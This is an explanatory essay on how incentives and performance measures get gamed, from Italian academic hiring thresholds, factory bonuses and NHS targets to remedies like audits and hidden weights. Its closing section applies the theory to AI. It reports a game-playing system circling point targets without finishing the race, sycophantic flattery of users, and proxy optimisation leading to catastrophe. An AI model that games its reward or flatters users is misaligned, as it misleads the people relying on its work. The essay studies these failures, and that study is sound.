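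The Leiden Manifesto, a 2015 set of principles for the responsible use of research metrics, recommends a suite of indicators because a single one invites gaming. Baccini and colleagues argued that Italy had used several indicators and researchers had gamed them anyway. They added that expert judgement had not prevented this either, because candidates who missed the thresholds did not reach the committee that made the final decision.

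The Italian case is limited evidence against using several indicators, because two of its three measures depended on citations and all three on the same publications, so a single tactic could raise them together. A set of indicators that also covered teaching, or the quality of a few papers the committee had read, would have been harder to satisfy by adding three references. The case does show that the number of measures in a scheme is a poor guide to how well it resists gaming.

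### Paying for papers in Australia and China

Australia is an older and equally disputed case. From the 1990s, its government distributed part of university research funding by number of publications, with little regard for their quality. Linda Butler reported in 2003 that Australia's share of the world's indexed papers had risen by about a quarter over a decade, while their citation impact had fallen from sixth to tenth place among eleven wealthy countries. She blamed the funding formula, which, in the terms of the multitask model, had led universities to divert effort from unmeasured quality to the publication counts it rewarded.

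Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström disputed this in 2017, arguing that Australian research had improved in quality as well as quantity after the formula came in. Abramo and colleagues list four published replies from other scholars in the same journal. The disagreement is partly about timing. Citations take years to accumulate and the formula changed gradually, so researchers who expect its effect in different years can reach different answers. The Italian thresholds are easier to study because they took effect all at once and applied to only some disciplines.

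China went further than either country in paying individuals. Many of its universities gave cash for papers in journals listed in the Science Citation Index, a commercial database, and a few paid more than $100,000 for one article in *Nature* or *Science*. In February 2020, two government ministries told universities to stop rewarding staff for the number of indexed papers and to stop using such counts as the direct basis for promotion. Evaluators were to judge a small number of representative works instead, which removes the reward for splitting one study into several papers.

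### Italy abolishes the habilitation

Italy has now abandoned the habilitation, though mostly for other reasons. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Universities* reports that more than 71,000 people had qualified since 2012 but fewer than 40,000 had obtained posts, and that the procedure had led to over 2,500 court appeals between 2013 and 2024. Parliament gave final approval in July 2026 to a reform named after the universities minister, Anna Maria Bernini.

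Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 16 luglio 2026, n. 129* (2026) replaces the national qualification with minimum requirements that candidates declare they meet. The ministry sets these requirements for each discipline on a proposal from ANVUR. The ministry must consider teaching, research experience, participation in competitively funded projects, and minimum indicators of the quantity, continuity and timing of a candidate's publications.

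A panel at the university then checks the declaration. For professorships, the panel usually has five members. The university chooses one, and the other four are outsiders drawn by lot from the ministry's lists. The panel members assess 10 to 15 publications, discuss them with the candidate and watch the candidate teach. After three years ANVUR evaluates the people appointed, and the results affect the university's funding.

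The law does not mention citations or the h-index among the requirements. If the ministry's decree also omits them, self-citation will lose much of its value at the entry stage, but minimum publication counts will still reward researchers for dividing their work into more papers. The decree was due within 90 days after the law took effect in August. Ciavarella and Cacucciolo (2026), in *Reclutamento universitario*, wrote on 4 November that the implementing decrees were late. The old rules still apply until the ministry issues them.

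Ciavarella, who had co-written the 2019 rebuttal, now criticised the distorting effects of numerical thresholds. He and Cacucciolo cited John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry despite a modest number of publications. They thought the reform went in the right direction but was still mainly bibliometric. They wanted the later evaluation of appointments to carry a guaranteed minimum weight in university funding, so that a department that hired badly would lose funding.

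Antoniotti (2026), in *Concorsi universitari*, was less impressed, writing that the law abolished the habilitation "only a little". He argued that universities would keep favouring internal candidates unless Italy separated the promotion of existing staff from recruitment, which should be open only to outsiders. Il Sole 24 Ore also reported fears of nepotism on the new panels. The thresholds were meant to solve these problems in 2010, and the main safeguard replacing them is the selection of outside panel members by lot.

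### The return to peer judgement

Other European institutions are also moving from counts to expert judgement. Hundreds of universities, funders and agencies, including ANVUR, have signed the July 2022 agreement that led to the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA). They promise to rely mainly on peer review, supported by metrics, and to stop using the h-index and journal-based metrics inappropriately. Early signatories have until the end of 2027 to show that they have reviewed their criteria at least once, so there is little evidence yet on whether researchers have changed how they publish or cite.

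Panels of academics have always read and graded the work that universities submit to the United Kingdom's Research Excellence Framework (REF), and their grades determine a large share of public research funding. In the 2021 round, some panels could also consult citation counts. In December 2025, after a three-month pause, the funding bodies revised the plans for REF 2029. Research outputs will count for 55 per cent of the result, research's impact outside universities for 25 per cent, and strategy, people and research environment for 20 per cent.

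These three parts differ from each other more than Italy's three measures did. A few added references would not improve a university's account of how it treats its staff, and would do little for a paper that a panel reads. But universities write much of the evidence on impact and environment themselves and choose which work to submit, so they have reason to put effort into presentation and selection. Panels also cost far more than citation counts, which makes them hard to use for every promotion.

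## How often does measured work crowd out the rest in experiments?

Researchers still dispute how far Italy's thresholds changed citation habits, partly because the rules reached the whole country at once and left no comparison group. The UK's GP pay scheme had the same problem. Experiments avoid it by giving an incentive to some people and withholding it from others. They can also check the conditions under which the theory predicts effort diversion. The tasks must be substitutes, the agent must be willing to do some of the unmeasured work without pay, and the principal must be unable to see that work, though in real workplaces the principal often can.

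### Two tasks in a laboratory

In the laboratory, researchers can design tasks to be substitutes. Fehr and Schmidt (2004), in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, had students in Munich play employers and employees. Each employee chose an effort between 1 and 10 on each of two tasks, at a cost that depended only on the total. The employer earned ten times the product of the two efforts, so effort on one task was worth little without effort on the other. The employer could see both efforts, but a contract could cover only the first.

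Employers chose between two contracts. One paid a fixed wage plus a piece rate for effort on task one. The other paid a fixed wage and announced a bonus that the employer was free not to pay. Partners were anonymous and met only once, so nobody could build a reputation.

If everyone cared only about money, the employee would not expect a bonus and would do the minimum on both tasks, leaving the employer with nothing. Under the best piece-rate contract, the employee would put 9 units of effort into task one and the minimum of 1 into task two, and the employer would earn 40. Splitting the same ten units evenly would have produced 250 before wages instead of 90. Selfish employers should still choose the piece rate over the bonus, since it would earn them more.

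Most employers chose the bonus contract. Across 330 contract offers, almost all employees on piece rates neglected task two, as the theory predicts. Under bonus contracts, many employers rewarded high effort on both tasks, and many employees expected this and worked hard. The results were much better than under piece rates. Fehr and Schmidt attribute this to a concern for fairness, which the standard multitask model leaves out. Fairness was not enough to make piece rates work, however. Some employers added a generous fixed wage, but too few employees responded with effort on task two to make that worthwhile.

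The voluntary bonus worked because the employer could see the effort that the contract left out. If nobody can see how carefully a worker packs a box, the employer has no basis for rewarding care.

### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers who did simple jobs such as packaging at five factories in the Chinese province of Fujian. The factories made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5 per cent of the products and did not record who had made them. To study the work that employers could not see, the researchers hired inspectors to check every item without the workers' knowledge.

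After a baseline period, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target. The others received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped. The bonus averaged about 40 per cent of base pay.

Output was 16.2 per cent higher with the bonus than with the encouraging letter alone, and the defect rate was an estimated 72.4 per cent higher. But defects rose from 1.2 to 1.6 per cent of the mistakes workers could have made, an increase of only about a third. The larger estimate comes from comparing each worker with their own record in the other rounds, on a logarithmic scale. Because about a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, the researchers added a tiny number to every record before taking logarithms, and they report that its size did not affect the results. Output rose even after subtracting defective work,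 so whether the employer gained depends on how much a defect costs.

The average combines very different results from factories that paid an hourly wage and factories that already paid by the piece. Among hourly workers, the bonus raised output by 29.0 per cent and the defect rate by 97.0 per cent. Among piece-rate workers, it raised output by only 3.7 per cent and had no significant effect on defects. This result also appears in the published version (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018).

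The simple teacher example does not predict this difference, because each rise in the pay rate removes the same amount of writing until none is left, whatever the starting rate. Hong and colleagues get a smaller effect at higher rates by assuming that extra speed gets harder to produce as workers speed up, so a worker who already hurries for a piece rate has little speed to add. Their explanation fits the data, but the researchers assigned only the bonus at random. The factories had chosen their own base pay, usually to suit their main products, so other differences between factories could have contributed.

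The encouraging letter offered no money, but it raised output by about 9 per cent over the baseline, which the theory did not predict. Defects did not rise significantly once the researchers compared workers with their own baseline. This suggests that workers could go faster without becoming careless, and that they cut back on care only when they were paid for speed. The letter raised output among hourly-paid workers and had almost no effect on the others.

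### When the employer can see quality

Tanjim Hossain and John List, two members of the same team, had run an earlier experiment in one of these factories. They also paid a bonus for quantity, but for tasks whose quality managers could check, and found no loss of quality. In a study of American windscreen fitters on piece rates, workers had to replace badly fitted windscreens at their own cost, which gave them a reason to be careful.

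Academic referees show the same contrast within a single job. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and Laszlo Sandor paid referees at an economics journal to submit their reports on time. Reports arrived much sooner, and the quality of the referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not suffer. Their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

Omar Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found that workers on piece rates produced better work than workers on a flat wage, although the multitask model predicts the reverse. Their explanation, as summarised in Manthei and Sliwka's *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations* (2018), is that workers can infer from the pay scheme how well the employer can monitor them. A worker might reason that an employer would risk paying by the piece only if it could detect poor quality. If so, the protection of quality depends on what workers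 believe, and it could disappear once they learn that nobody is checking.

### A bank that began to measure every product

Manthei and Sliwka studied a German retail bank with more than 250 branches. Staff sold loans, investment products, savings plans and credit cards. Branch managers divided a bonus pool among them, but had no figures on what each person sold. From July 2003, managers in 23 branches could see each employee's profits and had to use them to set targets and share out the bonus. The other branches continued as before.

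Total profit rose by about 2 per cent in the 23 branches. Profit from investment products rose by 18 per cent. Profit from savings plans rose by 42 per cent, though a government plan to abolish a subsidy had created a rush for them. Loans, which supplied more than 90 per cent of profits, did not change overall.

According to the economists, busy managers had been watching the most profitable product more closely than the rest. They learned more about an employee's total contribution from an hour spent checking loans than from an hour spent checking credit cards. Staff therefore had weaker incentives to sell the smaller products, and the new figures corrected this. Evaluators of balanced scorecards also ignored some of their measures, but better information helped in the managers' case.

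In branches with six or fewer full-time staff, profit from investment products rose by about 28 per cent, but profit from loans fell by 2.75 per cent, and total profit did not change significantly. Everyone in these branches sold every product, so selling investments took time away from loans. Larger branches could let staff specialise, and there investment profits rose by 15 per cent without a fall in loans. This matches Holmstrom and Milgrom's point that the problem depends on one person doing both tasks. Few of the 23 branches were small, but the result held when the economists left out each small branch in turn.

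Staff also appear to have delayed sales until the sales would count towards their own figures, though the evidence is statistically weak. They learned of the change two months in advance and arranged about 11 per cent more customer appointments during those months, but profits rose only once the bank began to record individual results. June appointments also predicted July profits more strongly in these branches than elsewhere. The study measured appointments and profits, so it cannot show whether the extra investment products suited the customers.

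### Nursing homes and medical groups

Health care has few randomised tests, but some policies cover only some measures or regions. One, the Nursing Home Quality Initiative, required American nursing homes to publish their scores on selected aspects of care. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that reported scores improved and unreported ones got worse. She found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they devoted to quality, which suggests that they shifted effort from unreported to reported aspects of care. The policy attached no bonus to the scores, but customers began to respond to them.

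Lu's companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, found that nonprofit homes responded to the report cards as strongly as commercial ones, though people might expect homes without shareholders to protect care that nobody reports. The nonprofits' quality also rose on the aspects the policy disclosed and fell on those it disclosed less.

*Can you get what you pay for?* (Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal, 2010) studied bonuses for medical groups in California, using groups in Washington and Oregon as a comparison. The insurer PacifiCare introduced a small programme in 2002. In 2003 it joined five other insurers in a programme that offered the average group roughly ten times as much and paid out more than $122 million in 2004.

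The small programme had little effect. Under the large one, cervical cancer screening rose by 3.5 percentage points relative to the comparison groups in the first year and 6 points in the second. Most other paid measures showed no clear gain.

Chlamydia screening, which was unpaid at first, fell behind the comparison groups by 2.5 points under the small programme and 5.3 points in the first year of the large one. The gap narrowed to 1.6 points, no longer statistically significant, when insurers began to pay for it in 2004. The economists had expected some unpaid care to improve along with the paid care, because several of the paid tests required a practice to find the right patients and book them in. A computerised reminder system that did this for cervical screening could also do it for chlamydia screening, and groups that did well on one tended to do well on the other. Mullen and colleagues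 suggest that extending a reminder system still costs something, and groups had no reason to bear even a small cost without payment.

Scottish GPs, by contrast, did more unpaid recording for patients already in the pay scheme. Chlamydia screening was for women aged 16 to 26 and cervical screening was for those aged 21 to 64, so the two tests had few patients in common.

Performance sometimes fell even on measures that earned bonuses. The use of preferred antibiotics, which only the small programme rewarded, fell by about 3 points relative to the comparison groups. Asthma prescribing was rewarded in the large programme, yet it fell by about 8 points relative to its earlier trend in California. Five of the six measures in that programme rewarded finding and scheduling patients, while prescribing depends on doctors' time. A low payment for one measure can therefore divert effort from it in much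 the same way as no payment. The asthma result is uncertain because the difference from the seven comparison groups was only 2.3 points and not significant. Mullen and colleagues concluded that the bonuses had caused neither a major improvement nor a notable disruption.

### Diversion against spillover

The table sorts the main results by how the tasks were related.

| Study | Relation between tasks | Measured or favoured work | Other work | Did the theory foresee it? |
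|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt, piece rates | Substitutes by design | High effort on task one | Almost all neglected task two | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues, hourly-paid workers | Substitutes | Output up 29.0% | Defect rate up 97.0% | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues, piece-rate workers | Probably substitutes | Output up 3.7% | No significant change in defects | Only with added assumptions |
| Manthei and Sliwka, small branches | Substitutes | Investment profits up 28% | Loan profits down 2.75% | Yes |
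| Manthei and Sliwka, larger branches | Split between staff | Investment profits up 15% | No significant change in loans | Yes |
| Lu, nursing homes | Probably substitutes | Reported scores improved | Unreported scores got worse | Yes |
| Mullen and colleagues, screening | Expected complements | Cervical screening up 3.5 to 6 points | Chlamydia screening 2.5 to 5.3 points behind while unpaid | No |

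The theory's good record in the last column is partly circular, because in the factories and nursing homes the main evidence that the tasks were substitutes is that one got worse when the other improved. Only the laboratory study set in advance whether the tasks were substitutes. Mullen and colleagues predicted this from how medical practices work, but were wrong about chlamydia screening.

Earlier tests had more mixed results. Hong and colleagues describe 16 that compared work covered by an incentive with work that was not. Five found that some effort shifted away from the other work, seven found no clear effect on it, and two found that quality improved. The remaining two, the study of referees and a study that paid students for academic performance, found harm in only some of their results. Paying students harmed the unrewarded work of low achievers but not of high achievers. The seven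 without a clear effect include trials in Kenya and India, where teachers' bonuses raised results on the rewarded measures without lowering the others, contrary to what opponents of test-based pay would expect.

Reclassifying one of the seven would make the count six against six. That study, by Florian Englmaier and colleagues, made piece rates more prominent to workers. Hong and colleagues cite a 2014 version that found no significant effect on quality, while Manthei and Sliwka cite a 2016 paper, apparently a later version, in which quality fell.

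A tally like this cannot show how often diversion happens in ordinary workplaces, partly because the studies cover very different jobs. Hong and colleagues also argue that in most earlier studies, workers knew their employer could see the unrewarded work and expected to keep working for that employer. Such workers have reason to protect quality even without a bonus for it. When inspectors checked in secret, the bonus substantially reduced quality, but only among workers who had previously been paid by the hour.

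## Which designs reduce gaming?

The Chinese factories could have protected quality by offering a smaller bonus, inspecting more products, or giving fast work and careful work to different people. Researchers have tested some remedies like these in real institutions, while others exist only as mathematical models. Each relies on some trait of the agent, such as a dislike of risk or a fear of being caught, so it can work on an AI system only if the system has that trait.

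### Weaker incentives

A smaller bonus gives the agent less reason to neglect unmeasured work or game the measure, but the principal gets less measured work. *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022) reports a randomised trial in 230 Pakistani schools. Under their plan for the trial, *Subjective versus Objective Performance Pay for Teachers* (2019), every teacher in the control group would get the same raise of about 7 per cent. In another group, teachers' raises depended on their pupils' test scores. Those scores rose, but the quality of teaching fell.

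Weak incentives rely on agents doing useful work without a bonus. Scotland's experience after abolishing its GP pay scheme suggests they may do less of that work.

A weak incentive on one task can also cause trouble if the agent still has a strong incentive on another. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the right pay for a delivery driver would depend on who owns the van. If the company owns it, a fixed wage is best, because a bonus per delivery would make the driver neglect the van. A driver who owns the van already gains from looking after it and would spend too much time on that if paid a fixed wage, so the company should pay well for deliveries.

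### Banning competing activities

An employer can also encourage the work it wants by removing the alternatives. Holmstrom and Milgrom studied an agent who can spend working hours on private business, such as personal phone calls. They assumed that the employer can forbid an activity but can't limit the time spent on it.

Under their Proposition 3, the employer should allow a private activity only if the agent's average gain per hour from it exceeds the value of an hour to the employer. In the proof, the agent's total working time depends only on the pay rate, so banning an activity moves every hour spent on it to the employer's work. Without a ban, the agent continues the activity until another hour of it would bring in less than the pay rate. If the pay rate is low, the agent continues long after the time would have been worth more to the employer.

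Suppose an hour of work is worth 1 to the employer, and t hours of private business are worth 1.5t − ½t² to the agent. At a pay rate of 0.2, the agent spends 1.3 hours on private business and gains 1.1, but the employer would have gained 1.3 from those hours, so a ban is better. At a rate of 0.8, the agent spends only 0.7 hours on it and gains 0.8, which is more than the 0.7 the employer loses, so the employer should allow it.

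As in the general model, the best pay rate is lower when work is hard to measure or workers are risk-averse. Under Proposition 4, a lower pay rate means that more activities should be banned. Holmstrom and Milgrom interpret the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure.

The evidence for this is indirect. Electronics firms preferred employed salespeople where sales were hard to measure, possibly because a firm can more easily stop its employees from selling other manufacturers' products. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain this pattern by who owns the customers' goodwill.

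A ban works only if the employer can detect violations. It also doesn't protect unmeasured work if the employer pays a bonus for something else. If the bonus rewards only speed, for example, the agent will put the hours freed by the ban into speed.

### Separating jobs by measurability

An employer can give the tasks it can't measure well to a different person. Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled an employer who divides many small tasks between two identical workers.

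Proposition 5 states that two workers should never share responsibility for a task. Paying someone for a task exposes them to luck in how it is measured, so sharing a task exposes both workers to that luck. If the employer instead puts each worker in sole charge of some of the shared tasks, each can work the same hours and bear less risk.

Under Proposition 6, when one worker works longer hours than the other, the hard-to-measure tasks should go to the worker with shorter hours and weaker incentives. A worker who can move time freely between tasks must earn the same effective rate on all of them, and the worker with longer hours needs a higher rate. The cost of the risk in a task grows with the square of that rate times the error variance of the measure. Suppose the two rates are 1 and 2, two equally long tasks have error variances of 9 and 1, and the risk-aversion coefficient r is 1. The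 risk costs 6.5 if the worker on the lower rate does the noisier task, and 18.5 if the worker on the higher rate does it.

They also proved, in Proposition 7, that the jobs should differ even though the workers are identical. The employer can then offer strong rewards in the easily measured job without drawing effort away from the other tasks.

Results from the German bank's larger branches, where staff could specialise, offer some support. But those branches may have differed in other ways, and the bank had not divided jobs by how easily it could measure them.

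Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that some work can't be divided between people, since the same person determines both how quickly and how carefully a box is packed. Their model also leaves out complementary tasks, such as marking essays and planning grammar lessons, where splitting the work would lose the benefit of having one person do both.

In the model, separating jobs saves money because workers dislike risk. But Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an agent's ability to manipulate a measure can have the same effect as noise, because manipulation wastes resources. The argument could therefore also apply to an agent that is indifferent to risk but can manipulate its scores.

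### Unpredictable weights

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, studied a scheme in which the employer deliberately hides how the measures will be weighted. The employer wants the agent to work on two tasks but doesn't know which one the agent finds easier. Higher pay for the harder task would persuade the agent to work on both, but the same contract would be even more attractive to an agent who finds that task easy. They proved that if pay is linear and the agent knows the weights, no choice of contracts can get both types of agent to work on both tasks.

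Suppose the employer instead announces that a coin toss will decide which task earns the higher rate, and the agent must choose his efforts before learning the result. An agent who neglects one task will earn little if the coin picks it. If he dislikes risk, he can protect himself by working on both.

The table applies their formulas to an agent who finds the harder task 1.5 times as tiring as the easier one. A coin flip determines which task pays 2.5 per unit of effort, and the other pays nothing.

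| Risk aversion (r) | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

A risk-neutral agent responds only to the average rate of 1.25 on each task, so he ignores the harder task, just as he would if the employer openly paid 1.25 for both. The coin toss changes how an agent divides his effort only if he dislikes risk.

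Because the agent dislikes risk, the employer must pay him more to accept the gamble. Ederer and colleagues proved that a suitable open contract is better in any of the following cases:

- The employer knows which task the agent finds easier.
- The agent finds both tasks equally easy, and the errors in the two measures are not perfectly correlated.
- The agent's dislike of risk is too weak to make him work on both tasks.
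- The employer's need for balanced effort is no stronger than the agent's preference for the easier task.

The hidden scheme is better when the employer values balance enough and the agent either only slightly prefers one task or strongly dislikes risk while the measures are accurate. It is also better when the errors in the two measures are small or move closely together. If the errors are large and independent, paying for both tasks lets good luck on one offset bad luck on the other, and the hidden scheme's coin toss loses some of that protection. In the most favourable cases, the employer does almost as well as if it knew which task the agent found easier.

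These comparisons cover only linear pay. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated open contract could match any of their random ones at lower cost, but argue that such a contract would be hard to describe and understand.

Their results are theoretical, but organisations have considered hiding their methods. *U.S. News* published the formula for its influential ranking of American law schools. Some schools enrolled fewer full-time students to raise their median admission scores, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. In 2010 the magazine indicated that it would no longer disclose all the key details of its method.

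### Targets hidden until afterwards

*Targets, inspections, and transparency* (Bevan and Hood, 2004) reports that in the first two years of the NHS star ratings, until about a week before publication, managers knew only that the ratings would reflect the government's stated priorities. In the third year, after demands for more transparency, inspectors published the list of targets. Bevan and Hood compared calls for still more detail to asking that every speed camera display when it is switched on and what speed triggers it.

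In a later article, Bevan and Hood proposed that the government publish how it assesses hospitals and, afterwards, what it measured, but keep some details uncertain during the year. They compared this to a lottery whose rules are public but whose numbers nobody knows in advance.

Unlike the coin toss, this can work on an agent who doesn't mind risk, because it withholds information the agent needs to game the target. An ambulance service can't reclassify just the calls that missed the deadline if it doesn't know whether the deadline is seven, eight or nine minutes.

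Bevan and Hood use the example of Harold Shipman, an English GP who murdered many of his patients. Statistical monitoring of deaths, applied to old records, would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood thought that if Shipman had known the threshold for an investigation, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it.

The change in the star ratings was not a controlled test of secrecy. Ambulance response times improved sharply in 2002–03, the first year with published targets, which suggests that hiding a target may also weaken its good effects. Secrecy can seem unfair too, as it did to staff at Global Financial Services.

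### Selective audits

A principal that can't check all unmeasured work can check some of it. *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 1999) proposes auditing the less visible tasks only when an agent does very well on the visible ones. A school could, for instance, inspect the writing lessons of teachers whose pupils got high test scores, and pay more if the lessons were good. Because teachers would have to do well on both tasks to earn the larger reward, effort on one would make effort on the other more worthwhile, and the school could safely offer a stronger bonus for test scores.

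This result is theoretical and holds only if the agent's prudence (how strongly uncertainty about income makes them save as a precaution) is more than three times their risk aversion. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the two are equal, so their agent does not meet the condition.

In a field test of ordinary audits, *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) randomly varied inspections of Chilean vendors who sold illegal fish, and sent mystery shoppers to track what was on sale. Inspections worked less well when they followed a predictable schedule. More frequent inspections also worked less well, because vendors learned the routine faster. According to the Cato Institute's summary of the trial, vendors responded by hiding and freezing the illegal fish.

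Audits can also divert effort. The Cato Institute's *Can Audits Backfire?* reports that public purchasing officials in Chile who had been through an audit moved purchases from auctions to direct contracts, which auditors checked differently. Competition fell, and prices rose for some products, although the audits enforced rules meant to encourage auctions.

Audits depend on agents fearing being caught and being unable to predict or avoid the check. Bevan and Hood recommended random visits and thorough checks of the data behind the targets, but noted that staff often tip off inspectors of American and Australian nursing homes. They expected their proposals only to reduce gaming.

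### Judgement alongside the numbers

A manager who sees the work can reward parts of it that no measure covers. In the Pakistani trial, another group's raises depended on their managers' judgement. The planned ratings ran from 0 to 100, each with a short justification. Andrabi and Brown found that test scores rose about as much as under test-based pay, while pupils did better on other outcomes. Teachers' attendance also rose. Much of the difference came from noise in test scores and the way test-based pay distorted teachers' effort.

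This is the strongest experimental evidence for any remedy in this section, but it comes from one setting, where the judge was a supervisor at the same school. The method assumes that the judge can see the unmeasured work and will assess it honestly, and that agents can't easily deceive or flatter the judge. The abandoned bonus scheme at Global Financial Services shows how much the method depends on the judge.

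### Replacing measures

If agents gradually learn a measure's weaknesses, the principal can replace the measure before they learn too much. Goddard and Smith rate constant review of a scheme as helpful against seven of the nine problems in their guide, and careful audits of the data as helpful against only three. These ratings are their judgement, not experimental results.

Replacing measures can lower recorded quality, which fell as soon as the NHS in England stopped paying GPs for some indicators. A principal could reduce this loss by continuing to check retired measures at random, so that agents would not know which ones might count again.

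Regularly replacing a measure assumes that agents need time to find its gaps and can't guess what will replace it. The evidence from Chilean fish vendors suggests that the number of checks matters as well as the time. An agent that gets feedback from a measure thousands of times in a few days may learn the measure's weaknesses long before its scheduled replacement.

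## How far does the model of a human agent fit an AI system?

Researchers have applied the economics of human agents to AI, first as an analogy and later in formal models, although many remedies for gaming depend on human traits. The theory applies well to AI in describing what a reward leaves out, but less well in explaining why an agent responds to the reward.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

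A contract is incomplete if it does not cover every situation that may arise. An order for peas, for example, may not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that the reward function of an AI system, the rule that assigns its rewards, is incomplete for similar reasons. Designers cannot foresee every situation, some goals take too much work to specify, and nobody yet knows how to express others as a reward. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

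Human agents have interests of their own, so an employer must give them a reason to do the work. The designer of an AI system chooses its goal, so in principle their goals are the same. But the system acts on the stated reward, and where that differs from what the designer meant, their goals conflict much as an employer's and an employee's do.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the multitask model to a self-driving car, which designers can easily reward for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but not for cooperating with other drivers. They suggest weakening the reward for arriving quickly so that an unreliable reward for cooperation still has an effect.

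"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" describes a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase is in her path, she walks around it, although her contract does not mention vases. She knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed, so law and custom fill the gap in the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

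That robot's only information about what people want is its reward. Today's language models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, and can usually predict that people would object to a broken vase. This has narrowed the gap since 2018, but a model that can predict the objection may still break the vase if training rewards only moving the boxes. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) still lists the lack of built-in common sense and values among the difficulties of delegating work to AI.

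### When a fixed proxy ends badly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much harm an incomplete reward can do. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the proxy reward covers only J of them. Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually means giving up some of another.

One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of these four quantities. Their squares can add up to at most 100. The system's reward counts only ad revenue and engagement quality.

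Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and the other two at 6, for a total of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement raises the total at first, to a maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But the reward peaks when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, and the total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that the loss can be much worse than this. However bad an outcome one names, a system that keeps optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually do at least as badly if two conditions hold. Pushing any attribute far enough must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to produce an outcome that bad.

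The proof starts with the acceptable state that has the highest proxy score. From there, the system can always score slightly higher by giving up a little of an attribute the proxy omits, so the state with the highest score must be unacceptable. In the teacher example, the school's loss had a limit because effort on writing could not fall below zero. An AI system can also damage things that nobody asked it to work on, and that damage may have no such limit.

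Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. One is to stop the system from changing the attributes that the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Designers would then have to protect many attributes they have not listed.

The other method is to keep updating the proxy. At each step, people choose the attributes where extra resources would add the most value, let the system run briefly, and choose again. This guarantees an improvement only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If it may waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. In the model, combining the two methods leads to the best possible outcome, but it requires the assumptions of both. People must also notice what the system is neglecting before the damage grows.

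*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about any fixed objective that judges only outcomes. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. A random or incompetent agent is safe because it cannot bring about extreme outcomes. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces good results, much as a weak bonus can. The argument assumes that a capable agent pursuing an arbitrary goal would leave the world far worse off than an agent that does nothing useful would.

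### A multitask model of an AI agent

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI training. A piece of work has N dimensions of quality, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity, and the developer evaluates only K of them. The agent divides a limited budget of effort, such as computation, among all N. More effort on a dimension always improves it, but with diminishing returns.

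The developer gives dimension i a true weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives it a reward weight rᵢ. The agent behaves as if its weight on each dimension were

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the developer evaluates the dimension
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if the developer does not

The *alignment gap* λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's real goals, drives the agent. Wang and Huang propose estimating it by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. They claim only that the agent's behaviour fits these weights, not that it calculates them.

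The *distortion index*, Dᵢ, is the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the true weight. It is 1 − λ for every unevaluated dimension and higher for every evaluated one.

By Proposition 1, the agent puts less than the ideal effort into the unevaluated dimensions, and the total value falls short of the best possible. The proof is by contradiction. The agent divides its effort so that the last unit brings the same weighted return on every dimension. If it put more than the ideal effort into a dimension with the lowest index, it would have to exceed the ideal on all the others too, which would take more effort than its budget allows.

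Wang and Huang use the index to explain *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI models to flatter or agree with users. If human raters struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing but wrong one, the reward gives too much weight to user satisfaction and too little to accuracy.

### Four equally valued dimensions

Suppose a task has four dimensions, each with a true weight of 1. Effort e on a dimension produces quality √e, and the agent has 4 units of effort. Reward weights equal the true weights, so the evaluation is accurate on the dimensions it covers. The table shows the results for λ = 0.5, except for the last column, which shows the total value for λ = 1, when the agent responds only to the evaluation.

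| Dimensions evaluated | Effort on each evaluated one | Effort on each unevaluated one | Total value | Total value if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 0.57 | 3.78 | 2.00 |
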